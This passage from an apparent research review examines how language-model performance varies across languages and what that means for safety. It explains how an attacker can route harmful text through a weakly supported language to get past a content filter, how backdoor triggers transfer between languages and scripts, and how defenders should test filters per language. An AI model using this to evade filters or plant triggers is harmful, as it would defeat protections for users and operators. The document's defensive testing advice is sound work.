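The 6-point error may not apply to other tasks or to languages with very little text. The 15 languages include Icelandic and Marathi, but none as poorly resourced as Yoruba. In addition, Enevoldsen and colleagues measured how well finished models answer questions in each language, not how well a skill taught only in English transfers to other languages.

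A model with a good score may still be unreliable when the details of a problem change. Accuracy was 1.7 points lower in English and 5.5 points lower in Russian on the generated versions than on the original problems. Neither the amount of text nor the distance from English predicted the size of the drop.

### Signals from the model's own predictions

Another approach is to measure how well the model predicts text in the new language. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) tried this for glossing (labelling the meaningful parts of words). Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, explained 95% of the variation in error between languages. The study suggests that software could offer automatic glosses only where the expected error is low enough. Perplexity measures competence more directly than the size of a language's Wikipedia does, but it requires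 text in the language. The study also had only nine main evaluation languages.

Formulas for pre-training are less useful for predicting success in an untested language. Longpre and colleagues explained 82% of the variation in loss for training mixtures they hadn't used to fit their formula, but this tested new mixtures rather than new languages. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) left out whole languages and had small errors for English, German, French and Spanish. However, a related language always stayed in the data, and it didn't repeat this test with other language families.

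A prediction also needs a margin of error. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction*, add confidence intervals to predictions and check whether the intervals are reliable. They also predict accuracy for separate classes of examples. Both would matter for a content filter, whose overall accuracy can be high even if it misses much of the harmful text.

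### A weak language limits attackers and defenders

If a model handles Yoruba badly, a stolen copy of a classifier will probably make more mistakes in Yoruba, and a translated backdoor trigger may not work. But a toxicity filter trained on English examples depends on the same kind of transfer, so it may also miss more harmful text in Yoruba. Safety training can also work less well in some languages than in others. Models can also learn artificial encodings that a filter for ordinary languages may not recognise.

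The prediction studies don't cover content filters, so the likely loss has to be estimated from other classifiers. After English training, the larger XLM-R mislabels 10.9% of inference pairs in English and 26.1% in Swahili. A filter with the same error rates would make 2.4 times as many mistakes in Swahili as in English. These could be missed harmful texts, false alarms or both, depending on the filter and its threshold.

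The two effects don't necessarily cancel out. An attacker can try several languages and use the one that works best, while a filter has to work in all of them. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful text in nine languages and 60% in a tenth. Its average is 91.5%, but an attacker who uses the tenth language gets 40% of harmful text through.

The filter may also be a much smaller model than the one it protects. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that larger models' performance drops less in languages with little text. Their published coefficients imply that if one language has about seven times as many web pages as another, the odds of a correct answer are roughly 2.8 times lower in the language with less text for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 1.7 times lower for a model with 25 billion. Part of this difference comes from large models approaching perfect scores, and the results are for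 mathematics rather than content filtering. Still, a small filter could miss a harmful request in a language that the large model handles well. Larger models can also be more susceptible to cross-lingual backdoors.

### What should a defender test?

A defender should report results for each language separately, as Enevoldsen and colleagues recommend, and count missed harmful texts separately from false alarms. The samples need to be large enough to estimate these rates precisely. If a filter catches 80 of 100 harmful texts in Swahili, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 400 texts and the same catch rate, it is about 4 points.

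Predictions can help choose which languages to test first, but the selection should include languages with little text and languages unrelated to the others. It should also cover the different ways people write a language. mBERT tagged mixed Hindi and English far worse when the Hindi was in Latin letters, and one backdoor worked in Hindi only when its trigger was in Latin letters.

Tests for backdoors should use several source languages, not only English, because another language may transfer better to the target. Turc and colleagues tested mBERT on natural language inference in Thai and compared its scores with the score from training on Thai itself. Training on Vietnamese recovered 6.5 points more of that score than training on English did.

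The defender also needs to test the exact model in use, and again after retraining, since results for one model can be poor predictors of results for another. Machine translation is a cheap way to produce test sentences, but someone who reads the language should check them. Machine-translated sentences raised mBERT's Hindi inference score, so a filter could look safer in such a test than it is.
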